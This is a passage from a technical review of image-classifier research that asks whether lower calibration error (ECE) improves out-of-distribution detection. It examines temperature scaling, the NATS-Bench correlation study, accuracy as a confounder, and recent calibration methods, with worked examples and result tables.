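In a two-class network, an image with a larger gap *d* has higher confidence than one with a smaller gap at every temperature *T*. Entropy falls as confidence rises, so it gives the same ranking in reverse. Changing *T* therefore cannot change the AUROC, however much it improves the ECE.

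Results from Azizmalayeri and colleagues support this. Two of their tasks have two classes, predicting hospital deaths (described earlier) and detecting signs of diabetic retinopathy in eye scans. They tested a ResNet and a transformer on each task, again multiplying one variable by 10, 100 or 1,000. Temperature scaling left all twelve AUROCs for maximum softmax probability unchanged to the decimal place reported. On the mortality task, it lowered the ResNet's ECE from 1.81% to 1.17%.

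With more classes, confidence depends on several gaps at once:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_k/T}}$$

Here *d<sub>k</sub>* is the gap between the largest logit and the logit of class *k*. Raising the temperature gives more weight to classes with logits far below the largest, so it can reverse which of two images has the higher confidence. For example, input A could have one logit of 5 and nine of 0, while input B has logits of 5 and 4 and eight of −10.

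| | Confidence, *T* = 1 | Entropy, *T* = 1 | Confidence, *T* = 2 | Entropy, *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Input B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

At *T* = 1, the classifier is more uncertain about B, because B's top two classes have similar probabilities. At *T* = 2, it is more uncertain about A, whose nine other classes now share over 40% of the probability, while B's other eight classes still get almost none. Scaling has therefore put the pair in the wrong order if A is a CIFAR-10 photograph and B a house number, or corrected the order if A is the house number and B the photograph.

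This mechanism does not favour correct swaps over wrong ones, which is consistent with the nearly even split between rises and falls. It also takes many swaps to make a difference. The 2-point loss for ResNet-110 on SVHN corresponds to a net change of about 5 million of the 260 million image pairs.

### Larger drops

Tao and colleagues repeated the before-and-after test on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Dual focal loss itself had a best temperature of 1 on both, so its scores didn't change. Most of the other scores also moved by less than a point, but five fell by more than two:

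| Network | Loss | OOD set | *T* | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MMCE | SVHN | 2.6 | 4.56 → 1.19 | 85.17 → 64.75 |
| DenseNet-121 | Inverse focal | SVHN | 2.8 | 4.61 → 1.07 | 74.08 → 67.78 |
| DenseNet-121 | Inverse focal | CIFAR-10-C | 2.8 | 4.61 → 1.07 | 76.72 → 72.51 |
| ResNet-50 | Inverse focal | CIFAR-10-C | 2.8 | 4.41 → 1.32 | 77.81 → 74.74 |
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | SVHN | 2.4 | 4.52 → 1.31 | 84.43 → 81.57 |

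The 20-point drop for MMCE stands out. The same network at the same temperature improved slightly on CIFAR-10-C, from 89.97% to 90.11%. Tao and colleagues don't comment on the drop, and their tables don't show what caused it.

The two papers together contain 40 comparisons in which the chosen temperature differed from 1. ECE fell in all of them, often by more than 3 points. AUROC rose in 19 and fell in 21, and the largest rise was 0.8 points. Even without the MMCE result, these comparisons show little AUROC benefit from better calibration.

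### Results on other image datasets

Azizmalayeri and colleagues included temperature scaling among their baseline detectors and reported that it improved AUROC by no more than 1% across all their experiments. That figure is more accurate for their patient records than for their images, where scores rose and fell by larger amounts.

The next table compares maximum softmax probability before and after scaling, averaged over three training runs. The "other datasets" column averages over several real image collections, including SVHN. The last column uses images from the training distribution with one input variable multiplied by 10.

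| Trained on | Network | AUROC, other datasets | AUROC, one variable × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 77.5 → 80.3 | 46.3 → 49.8 |
| MNIST | ResNet-32 | 98.3 → 94.8 | 52.5 → 53.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 57.3 → 58.2 | 14.3 → 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 88.4 → 88.3 | 88.0 → 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fully connected | 49.7 → 48.5 | 8.0 → 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 29.0 → 34.1 |

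On real datasets, three AUROC scores rose and three fell. The CIFAR-10 ResNet is the closest match to the networks in the calibration papers, and its ECE fell from 4.47% to 1.28% while its AUROC hardly changed. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, ECE fell by almost 9 points and AUROC rose by half a point.

The last column is more favourable to the claim, since all six scores rose, three of them by about 5 points. However, these are artificial inputs designed to provoke overconfidence, and four of the six scores remained below 50%. On another artificial set, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues made by altering images to raise the network's own loss, scaling lowered the AUROC for all six networks. For the MNIST ResNet, it fell from 59.7% to 6.0%, although ECE improved slightly, from 0.38% to 0.31%.

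### A different temperature for each image

The ranking argument assumes that every image gets the same temperature. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have the logits of the cat picture from the first section. Their confidences are equal at any shared temperature. If we use *T* = 1 for the familiar image and *T* = 2 for the unfamiliar one, their confidences are 0.68 and 0.42, and the detector can separate them.

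*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested methods of this kind on street scenes. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. The networks were trained on Cityscapes, which contains daytime photographs of European cities in mostly good weather. The OOD images came from Indian cities and from scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness. The classes stayed the same, so this was covariate shift, as with CIFAR-10-C. The uncertainty score was based on a network's average confidence over all the pixels in an image.

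De Jorge and colleagues tried two ways of varying the temperature, using only Cityscapes images for calibration. In the first, they sorted these images into 16 clusters by their features and chose a temperature for each cluster. A new image gets the temperature of its nearest cluster. In the second, called local temperature scaling, a small extra network takes the image and its logits as input and predicts a temperature for every pixel.

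Both methods improved OOD detection, probably because they gave OOD images higher temperatures, which lowered confidence on them relative to ordinary Cityscapes images. The abstract presents the improvement as evidence that better calibration helps, but clustering barely improved calibration on the OOD images, because no Cityscapes cluster resembled a snowy or night-time street. It still raised AUROC because those images tended to fall into clusters with high temperatures. Local temperature scaling did improve calibration on OOD images, especially in bad weather, while also giving them higher temperatures.

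The temperature in effect acted as a second OOD detector because it added information about how unusual an image looked, which a single temperature for all images cannot do. Calibration and detection can improve together this way, but the clustering result shows that detection can also improve when calibration contributes little.

In bad weather, local temperature scaling also made confidence much better at separating correctly labelled pixels from mislabelled ones. This second benefit matters more for robustness. AUROC alone would be misleading here, because among the networks de Jorge and colleagues compared, those that segmented the scenes more accurately tended to be worse at detecting the shift, and the best detector was a small 18-layer ResNet.

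### A temperature chosen for detection

The best temperature for detecting out-of-distribution images can be very far from the best-calibrated one. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced a detector called ODIN. It first shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, which tends to affect familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. It then divides the logits by the temperature *T* and uses the maximum softmax probability as its score.

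Liang and colleagues tried ten values of *T* between 1 and 1,000 and chose the one with the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, without regard to calibration. For their main example, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, they chose *T* = 1,000. The calibrating temperatures in this section's first table range from 0.8 to 2.8.

At *T* = 1,000, the probabilities are very badly calibrated. The cat picture's confidence would be 0.1004, barely above the minimum of 0.1, and other images would get nearly the same value. The DenseNet labels about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so its ECE at this temperature would be around 85 percentage points.

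The tiny differences between images still carry information. For a large *T* and *K* classes, confidence is approximately:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{U}{T}\right)$$

*U* is the largest logit minus the average logit, the quantity that Tian and colleagues split into length and angle. At a very high temperature, confidence therefore ranks images by *U*. In the two-input example, *U* is 4.5 for A and 12.1 for B, so the classifier remains more confident on B than on A however high the temperature.

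Against cropped Tiny ImageNet images, ODIN raised the DenseNet's AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1% and cut its FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. The gain on a Wide-ResNet was smaller, from 92.9% to 94.2% AUROC. These figures reflect both the temperature and the change to the image, so they don't isolate the temperature's effect. ODIN also had the advantage of tuning on images from the OOD dataset, although Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images made little difference. Even so, ODIN's score detects OOD images better than the ordinary softmax does, though it is about as badly calibrated as a score from an accurate ten-class network can be.

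### Whether temperature scaling is the right test

Mukhoti and colleagues don't think these results count against focal loss. They cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that temperature scaling fails under distribution shift, so a network calibrated this way on CIFAR-10 may still be badly calibrated on SVHN or on noisy photographs. On this view, the rescaling experiments test the wrong kind of calibration, and focal loss produces a better kind by regularising the network during training.

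The segmentation study supports the premise. Eight of its networks had ECEs below 2% on Cityscapes and between 18% and 22% on the bad-weather images. Temperature scaling tuned on Cityscapes left most of the bad-weather calibration error.

But even if the reply is right, a low ECE on the CIFAR-10 test set is not what improves detection, and that is the ECE all three focal loss papers report next to their AUROC scores. If calibration on the unfamiliar images is what matters, it has to be measured on those images, and none of the three papers does this. For SVHN, this would also require a different definition of calibration, because no softmax over the ten CIFAR-10 classes can meet the usual one on house numbers.

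AUROC changes little mainly because the same temperature applies to both familiar and shifted images, which leaves most of the ranking unchanged. With two classes, the ranking doesn't change at all. This would be true even if the temperature suited the shifted images perfectly, so its failure under shift is not the main reason.

Because the method nearly preserves the ranking, the test had little chance of showing a large gain in AUROC. But if ECE can fall by three quarters with no gain in AUROC, lowering ECE is not enough to improve detection, so the result doesn't support the claim that calibration causes detection.

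Rescaling can't rule out a common cause, such as a training method that improves both a network's calibration and its features. A low ECE before rescaling would then be a sign of good training and could help identify networks that detect OOD images well, even though lowering it afterwards doesn't improve detection. Testing this would take far more networks than the handful in these papers.

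## Correlations across thousands of architectures

Low ECE could be a sign of good OOD detection without causing it, but six or seven networks are too few to tell. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used thousands to test whether robustness can serve as a measure of calibration. Because correlation is symmetric, the results also bear on whether better-calibrated networks detect unfamiliar images better. Linwei Tao, Minjing Dong and Chang Xu, who co-wrote the study, had earlier used the same AUROC test to support dual focal loss.

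### The networks and the measurements

The networks come from research on neural architecture search, in which software looks for good network designs automatically. Training every candidate is expensive, so researchers publish collections of networks that are already trained. One of these is NATS-Bench, which Xuanyi Dong and colleagues released in 2021. It has two parts:

- The topology search space varies how a small building block, called a cell, is wired. A cell has four nodes joined by six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection that passes data on unchanged, or a "zero" operation that blocks it. That gives 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 designs, but many of them are equivalent, which leaves 6,466 distinct ones.
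- The size search space keeps one cell and varies the width of the network. Each of five layers can have one of eight widths, from 8 to 64 channels, for 8<sup>5</sup> = 32,768 designs.

Together these make 39,234 designs. NATS-Bench includes a version of each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The paper's total of 117,702 networks includes all three versions of each design.

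Tao, Zhu and colleagues took 102 measurements. Ninety of them come from five bin-based calibration measures, including ECE, each computed with nine bin counts, before and after temperature scaling. The other 12 include calibration measures that need no bins, the Brier score, and AUROC on SVHN and on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise. They computed AUROC only for the topology search space, so the evidence on OOD detection comes from 6,466 designs rather than 117,702 networks.

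They also used robustness results that Steffen Jung, Jovita Lukasik and Margret Keuper published in 2023 for the same designs. These results include each network's accuracy on several kinds of corrupted image and under adversarial attacks. One of the attacks, PGD (projected gradient descent), changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's loss, while keeping the total change to any pixel small.

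### How the correlations change with accuracy

Tao, Zhu and colleagues ranked the networks by accuracy on CIFAR-10, then calculated the Kendall correlation between ECE and every other measure among the top 1,000, the top 2,000, and so on. The next table gives coefficients from their appendix. A positive coefficient means the better-calibrated network of a pair tends to do better on the other measure.

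| Measure compared with ECE | Top 1,000 | Top 5,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, SVHN | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10-C (Gaussian noise) | 0.44 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy, clean images | 0.49 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Accuracy, Gaussian noise | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy, shot noise | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy, frost | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy, glass blur | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
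| Accuracy, snow | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy, PGD attack | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The claimed link is clear among the 1,000 most accurate networks. The correlation of 0.54 means that in 77% of pairs, the network with the lower ECE also has the higher AUROC on SVHN. With this many networks, a correlation that large can't be chance, whereas the correlations over six or seven losses could be.

Across all the networks, the link between calibration and AUROC disappears. The better-calibrated network has the higher AUROC in about 45% of pairs on SVHN and 49% on CIFAR-10-C, so using ECE to pick the network with the higher AUROC would be no better than choosing at random. Other calibration measures still agree with ECE. The version with equal-sized bins, for instance, has a correlation of at least 0.98 with ordinary ECE in every column. AUROC therefore fails as a substitute for a calibration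 measure when the networks differ widely in accuracy.

Tao, Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is "worth more caution when using AuC as a metric for evaluating the calibration". This casts doubt on their own reason for including AUROC in the study, which was that they took OOD performance to be a strong indicator of calibration, citing Mukhoti and colleagues.

They also write that most other robustness measures lose their correlation with ECE in the same way, but their appendix doesn't really support this. Among the top 5,000 architectures, all the corruption results in the table still correlate with ECE at between 0.32 and 0.53, while the correlations for both AUROCs have fallen to about zero. In this respect, AUROC behaves more like accuracy on clean images than accuracy on corrupted ones.

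### Accuracy as a confounder

Accuracy could be a confounder here, a third factor that affects both calibration and out-of-distribution detection and makes them move together even if neither affects the other. A network that has learned its classes well tends to be confident about familiar images, which leaves more room for unfamiliar ones to look uncertain. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) found that detectors based on thresholding a network's output performed roughly as well as the network's accuracy would suggest. On one set of scene photographs, where accuracy was low, several of these detectors struggled even to separate real images from synthetic noise.

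Accuracy can create a correlation in one group of networks and leave none in a larger group. The five networks in this example are invented:

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 4.0% | 92% |
| B | 93% | 4.6% | 90% |
| C | 92% | 5.2% | 88% |
| D | 75% | 2.0% | 75% |
| E | 55% | 4.3% | 60% |

Among A, B and C, the better-calibrated network in each pair always has the higher AUROC, so the Kendall correlation is 1. But that network is also always the more accurate one, so accuracy alone could explain the pattern. Adding D and E brings the correlation to exactly 0, because five of the ten pairs agree and five disagree. D has the lowest ECE of all because its modest confidence matches its modest accuracy, but it is poor at detecting unfamiliar images.

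Tao, Zhu and colleagues found that among networks with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but the full set showed no such trend. Weak networks can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) because they aren't overconfident. The researchers therefore advise against choosing a network by ECE alone and propose a score that averages accuracy with 1 − ECE.

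Accuracy also predicts AUROC better than ECE does, so it is the better first criterion for choosing among these networks for OOD detection. In the top 1,000, accuracy has a correlation with AUROC of 0.80 on SVHN and 0.83 on CIFAR-10-C.

A partial correlation estimates what remains of the link between ECE and AUROC after allowing for accuracy. Tao, Zhu and colleagues don't report one, but their coefficients are enough to calculate it:

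$$\tau_{EU\cdot A} = \frac{\tau_{EU} - \tau_{EA}\,\tau_{UA}}{\sqrt{(1-\tau_{EA}^2)(1-\tau_{UA}^2)}}$$

Here *E* stands for calibration as ranked by ECE, *U* for AUROC and *A* for accuracy. For SVHN in the top 1,000, the numerator is 0.54 − 0.49 × 0.80 = 0.148 and the denominator is 0.523.

| Networks | SVHN, before | SVHN, after | CIFAR-10-C, before | CIFAR-10-C, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
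| Top 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| All | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Among accurate networks, controlling for accuracy removes about half of the correlation on SVHN and nearly all of it on CIFAR-10-C. A modest correlation on SVHN seems to remain, though the adjustment is only approximate because it reduces each relationship to a single number and the published coefficients are rounded. In the training experiments, where the losses gave nearly equal accuracy, calibration appeared to correlate more strongly with detecting noise than with detecting house numbers. The order is reversed here, which suggests that neither pattern is dependable.

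Restricting the range of accuracy can also hide a correlation, because the differences between similarly accurate networks are small and random variation matters more. For example, the correlation between the same designs' ECEs on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 is 0.64 over the whole topology search space, 0.30 in the top 1,000 and 0.12 in the top 100. The top 1,000 is closer to practice, since few people would deploy a network with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an unadjusted correlation in that group is weak evidence about calibration itself.

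Tao, Zhu and colleagues suspect that selection of this kind also affected an earlier finding by Guo and colleagues that larger networks tend to be worse calibrated. In NATS-Bench this was true only in some cases, and on CIFAR-10 calibration first worsened with size and then improved. They suggest that the earlier finding may partly reflect survivorship bias, because researchers rarely study designs that perform badly.

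### Corruptions and adversarial attacks

The results for corrupted images give more support to the idea that calibration accompanies robustness in the strict sense. In the top 5,000, ECE has a correlation of 0.51 with accuracy under Gaussian noise but only 0.05 with accuracy on clean images, so clean accuracy can't explain the link. A better-calibrated network in this group is more likely to keep labelling noisy images correctly. The correlation drops to 0.30 over all the networks, so this tendency has many exceptions.

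AUROC on CIFAR-10-C can't substitute for accuracy on noisy images when comparing networks. Across all the networks, AUROC on Gaussian noise has a correlation of −0.18 with accuracy under Gaussian noise, so networks that were better at flagging noisy images tended to be slightly worse at classifying them. In the top 1,000, the same correlation is 0.73.

The PGD result deserves less weight than the paper gives it. Tao, Zhu and colleagues single out PGD accuracy as a measure that remains highly correlated with ECE when weaker networks are included. On CIFAR-10 the correlation does remain positive, though 0.27 is hardly high. On the other two datasets it changes sign:

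| Dataset | Top 1,000 | Top 5,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.43 | −0.19 | −0.49 |

Accuracy under attack can be misleading when clean accuracy varies a lot. On ImageNet16-120, the two correlate at −0.56 across all the networks, so the designs that best resist the attack tend to classify clean images poorly. Their resistance may come from responding weakly to any change in the image, including changes that matter.

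### Rankings that don't carry over

A network's calibration before temperature scaling is also a poor predictor of its calibration afterwards, which makes it harder to treat "well calibrated" as a stable property of a network design. On CIFAR-10, with 15 bins, the correlation between a network's ECE before and after scaling was close to zero (0.05 in the main text and −0.01 in the appendix).

Temperature scaling hardly changes AUROC, so it should leave the ranking of networks by AUROC nearly the same while reshuffling their ranking by ECE. AUROC therefore can't closely track ECE both before and after scaling. Anyone who claims that calibration predicts detection has to specify which ECE they mean, and there is no obvious reason to prefer ECE before scaling, since scaling takes little compute and most users would apply it.

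Part of the reshuffling is probably noise. Scaling removes much of the calibration error, and the small differences that remain depend heavily on the number of bins. Before scaling, ECE with 15 bins and ECE with 100 bins rank the networks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94. After scaling, the correlation is only 0.45. Average ECE after scaling is also roughly twice as high with 100 bins as with 15, and about five times as high with 500. With so many bins, some contain only a few images, and random gaps between confidence and accuracy raise the total because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap. The same problem affected the comparison of scaled losses in the previous section.

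The second finding is that calibration on one dataset says little about calibration on another. For the topology search space, the correlations between ECEs were:

| Datasets | Top 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet16-120 | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The low correlation in the first row is notable because the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same size and style. Both datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, but they contain different photographs of different classes. Tao, Zhu and colleagues find the correlation striking because they mistakenly say the two datasets contain the same images.

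In the size search space, the correlation between the two CIFAR datasets was even lower, at 0.03 across all networks. The exception was 11 vision transformers, a newer kind of network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. Their correlation was 0.53. Tao, Zhu and colleagues nevertheless group them with the convolutional networks, mainly because the transformers' ECEs on ImageNet16-120 didn't match those on the CIFAR datasets.

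These comparisons count against the idea that some designs are well calibrated on any test. They don't directly show that a network calibrated on CIFAR-10 will be miscalibrated on shifted images, because they retrain each design on the new dataset, whereas an OOD test keeps the trained network and changes only the images.

### How far the results extend

All the networks with AUROC scores are small convolutional networks built from the same kind of cell and trained the same way. The study varies the architecture and holds the loss constant, while the focal loss papers did the opposite. A weak correlation across architectures therefore doesn't rule out a loss that reliably improves both calibration and detection. Tao, Zhu and colleagues also trained six standard networks, including ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121, with cross-entropy, focal loss and MMCE, but they used these only to check their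 findings about calibration measures and didn't report AUROC for them.

The graph of correlations against the number of networks extends to 14,000, more than twice the 6,466 distinct designs, so the analysis seems to have counted equivalent designs more than once. If so, the "top 1,000" contains fewer than 1,000 distinct designs, which might explain a discrepancy in the appendix. For what should be the same top 1,000 networks, one table gives a correlation of 0.91 between ECE and a smoothed, bin-free version of it, and another gives −0.07. The AUROC coefficients come from the second table, so the values for the top 1,000 are less certain than two decimal places suggest. The near-zero values for the larger groups are less doubtful, because the two sets of tables broadly agree there.

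The paper also notes that its conclusions are limited to image classification, that it considers temperature scaling as the main way of recalibrating a trained network, and that it offers no theory to explain the correlations. Correlations across architectures can't establish causes, even after controlling for accuracy, because architectures differ in many other ways.

### Hundreds of ImageNet classifiers

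Galil and colleagues studied publicly available pretrained ImageNet classifiers, which differ in architecture, size and training method and so cover some of the variation missing from NATS-Bench. The first version of the work, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), compared 484 networks on familiar images and on images of new classes. Vision transformers performed best on every measure in both settings, including ECE on the familiar images.

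Vision transformers lead in both calibration and detection, but that doesn't show that ECE predicts detection among other networks or among vision transformers themselves. They may have other advantages that help with both, such as more training data or better features. In NATS-Bench, accuracy alone was enough to produce a similar pattern among the best networks.

The later version, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), tests 523 classifiers on familiar images only, and a companion paper covers new classes. Its AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is refinement rather than OOD detection. The paper also tests selective prediction, in which a network answers only when it is confident enough. One vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on the 47% of ImageNet images it was most confident about.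 A large convolutional network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach 99% no matter how few images it answered. Lowering its ECE with a single temperature would probably not help it reach 99%.

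## Wider method comparisons: gains in calibration against gains in detection

The focal loss papers compared a few training losses on SVHN and CIFAR-10-C. Papers from 2025 and 2026 cover more kinds of calibration methods and more OOD sets. Four of them propose a method that improves detection and, on at least some datasets, calibration. In a fifth, the best-calibrated method is worse at detection than some of the other methods. Several of the comparison methods in these papers cut ECE sharply but lowered AUROC.

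### Methods that improve both

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks are often best calibrated well before training ends. When a ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, ECE was lowest around epoch 60. After that, accuracy rose only slightly, but the network's confidence on training images it had earlier classified with low confidence rose almost to the level of the easy ones. The paper's method, EUA-Cal, keeps a frozen copy of the network from epoch 60 and adds two penalties to cross-entropy. One is the KL divergence between the frozen copy's probabilities for an image and the current network's. The other compares the current probabilities with a second prediction, based on how closely the image's features in the frozen copy match the average features of each class. Both penalties limit confidence mainly on images that were ambiguous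 to the early network.

In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) change only the classifier, the last part of a network, which turns features into logits. They train a network in the usual way, freeze its features and put a small new classifier on top. They then train this classifier for 40 epochs while switching off some of its weights at random. After each epoch, they adjust the share of weights kept by comparing average training confidence with a scaled-down training accuracy. Because the features stay fixed, this method, MaC-Cal, comes closer than most to changing calibration alone.

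RefCal, from Hebbalaguppe and colleagues, focuses mainly on the features instead. It trains them for 1,000 epochs with supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It then freezes them and trains a linear classifier with the user's choice of calibration loss.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, aimed to improve detection, and they also measured calibration. Their method, ELogitNorm, divides each image's logits by a number specific to that image during training.

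The table compares each method with an ordinary cross-entropy network. All figures are percentages, and where there are two OOD sets, the AUROC is averaged over both.

| Method | Trained on | OOD images | Training runs | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUA-Cal | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 3 for ECE, not stated for AUROC | 3.36 → 0.54 | 87.9 → 89.2 |
| EUA-Cal | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 3 for ECE, not stated for AUROC | 5.54 → 1.38 | 84.3 → 85.6 |
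| MaC-Cal | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | 1 | 4.11 → 0.92 | 88.1 → 88.9 |
| MaC-Cal | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 1 | 14.36 → 2.90 | 78.7 → 79.1 |
| RefCal | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Not stated for AUROC | Not reported | 95.9 → 97.5 |
| ELogitNorm | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3 | 3.3 → 1.8 | 91.5 → 98.3 |

The ELogitNorm network is a ResNet-18. The other ECEs come from ResNet-50s, though Ni and colleagues don't name the design behind their AUROCs.

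EUA-Cal raised AUROC by 1.31 points and lowered FPR95 by 1.79 points on average over its four pairs of datasets. AUROC rose in all four, by between 0.9 and 1.8 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the four pairs use only two training sets, and the gains are no larger than the spread between repeated runs that Tian and colleagues found on SVHN.

MaC-Cal's gains are smaller still and come from a single seed. Xie and colleagues also tested it on CIFAR-10 and found a similar rise of 0.9 points, so the effect on CIFAR-10 is probably real. It is small compared with the fall in ECE, which was over three quarters in both papers.

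### Better calibration, worse detection

When Xie and colleagues moved from CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, most of the methods they tested stopped improving detection. MbLS (margin-based label smoothing) penalises gaps between logits only when they exceed a margin. BalCAL combines an ordinary classifier with a fixed one, and PLP gradually freezes the network's upper layers during training. The AUROCs are again averages over two OOD sets.

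| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | ECE, Tiny ImageNet | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.36 | 87.91 | 5.54 | 84.31 |
| MbLS | 3.51 | 88.17 | 1.42 | 80.87 |
| BalCAL | 2.46 | 87.05 | 1.48 | 82.83 |
| PLP | 2.35 | 88.60 | 2.07 | 80.66 |
| MaC-Cal | 0.83 | 88.79 | 1.44 | 82.78 |
| EUA-Cal | 0.54 | 89.24 | 1.38 | 85.60 |

On Tiny ImageNet, all five calibration methods cut ECE by more than 60%, but four of them lost between 1.5 and 3.7 points of AUROC. MbLS, BalCAL, MaC-Cal and EUA-Cal have nearly the same ECE (1.38% to 1.48%), but their AUROCs span almost five points, so ECE is almost no help in choosing between these four for detection.

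Lower accuracy could explain part of the drop in detection, since PLP and MaC-Cal each reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by more than three points. It can't explain all of the drop, because MbLS left accuracy unchanged and BalCAL raised it slightly, yet both were worse at detection than plain cross-entropy.

The Kendall correlation between calibration and AUROC across the six methods, calculated from these averages, is 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on Tiny ImageNet. Neither is significant at the 5% level. The difference is still a reason for caution, because the literature relies heavily on CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 results alone would have looked like good evidence for the link.

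Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, report a similar split between calibration and detection on CIFAR-10 itself. Over three training runs, they compared their own method of estimating uncertainty, VOLTA, with ten others. VOLTA had the lowest ECE, 1.0%, but its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 80.2%. MC Dropout, which averages ten predictions made with different units of the network switched off, reached 84.2%. A hyperbolic classifier, which measures an image's distance from each class in a curved space, reached 86.1%. Ray and Srivastava give MC Dropout's ECE as 1.85% in one passage and above 4% in another, both worse than VOLTA's.

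This is weak evidence about whether calibration improves detection. VOLTA classifies features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the rival methods use a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The methods also use different detection scores. VOLTA's ECE depends on a temperature fitted to validation images, but its detection score uses a separate, fixed temperature of 0.1, so the calibration step does not affect its AUROC.

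### Better detection, poor calibration

The logit normalisation results separate the two qualities from the other side. Both the original method, LogitNorm, and its extension divide an image's logits by a scale *s* before computing cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{e^{z_y/s}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/s}}$$

Here *z<sub>y</sub>* is the logit of the correct class. In LogitNorm, *s* is a constant times the length of the image's logit vector, so doubling every logit also doubles *s* and leaves the loss unchanged. This prevents the network from reducing its loss just by scaling up its logits, the process that causes overconfidence under standard cross-entropy.

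Ding and colleagues found a side effect. The length of the logits is roughly proportional to the length of the image's feature vector, and LogitNorm squeezed the features towards zero and into a few dominant directions. Their replacement for *s* is the average distance from the image's features to the boundaries between the predicted class *c* and each of the others:

$$s = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{z_c - z_k}{\lVert w_c - w_k\rVert}$$

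*K* is the number of classes and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight vector for class *k*. Under LogitNorm, the scale reaches its minimum only where all the logits are zero, which is essentially a single point in feature space. Under ELogitNorm, the scale is zero wherever all the decision boundaries of the predicted class meet. For a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes, this region has 503 dimensions, so the features have far more room to spread out.

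Scaling can also be applied, or left out, when the trained network makes its predictions. Ding and colleagues measured ECE on CIFAR-10 all three ways:

| Scaling when predicting | Trained with cross-entropy | Trained with LogitNorm | Trained with ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw logits) | 3.3 | 58.7 | 26.7 |
| LogitNorm scaling | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| ELogitNorm scaling | 23.3 | 52.3 | 1.8 |

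ELogitNorm has the lowest ECE only with its own scaling. On raw logits, cross-entropy has a far lower ECE, so the table doesn't support the ELogitNorm paper's claim that its method is the best calibrated in every setting.

LogitNorm is the clearest case of a method improving detection but not calibration. It raised the average AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 90.7% to 96.7% on four far-OOD sets, and from 88.0% to 92.3% on two near-OOD sets. Its best ECE, 4.1%, is still worse than cross-entropy's 3.3%. It is underconfident on raw logits, where its average confidence must be about 36%, although it classifies 94% of the test images correctly. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also found worse calibration on CIFAR-100, where LogitNorm had an ECE of 67.8% and cross-entropy 5.95%.

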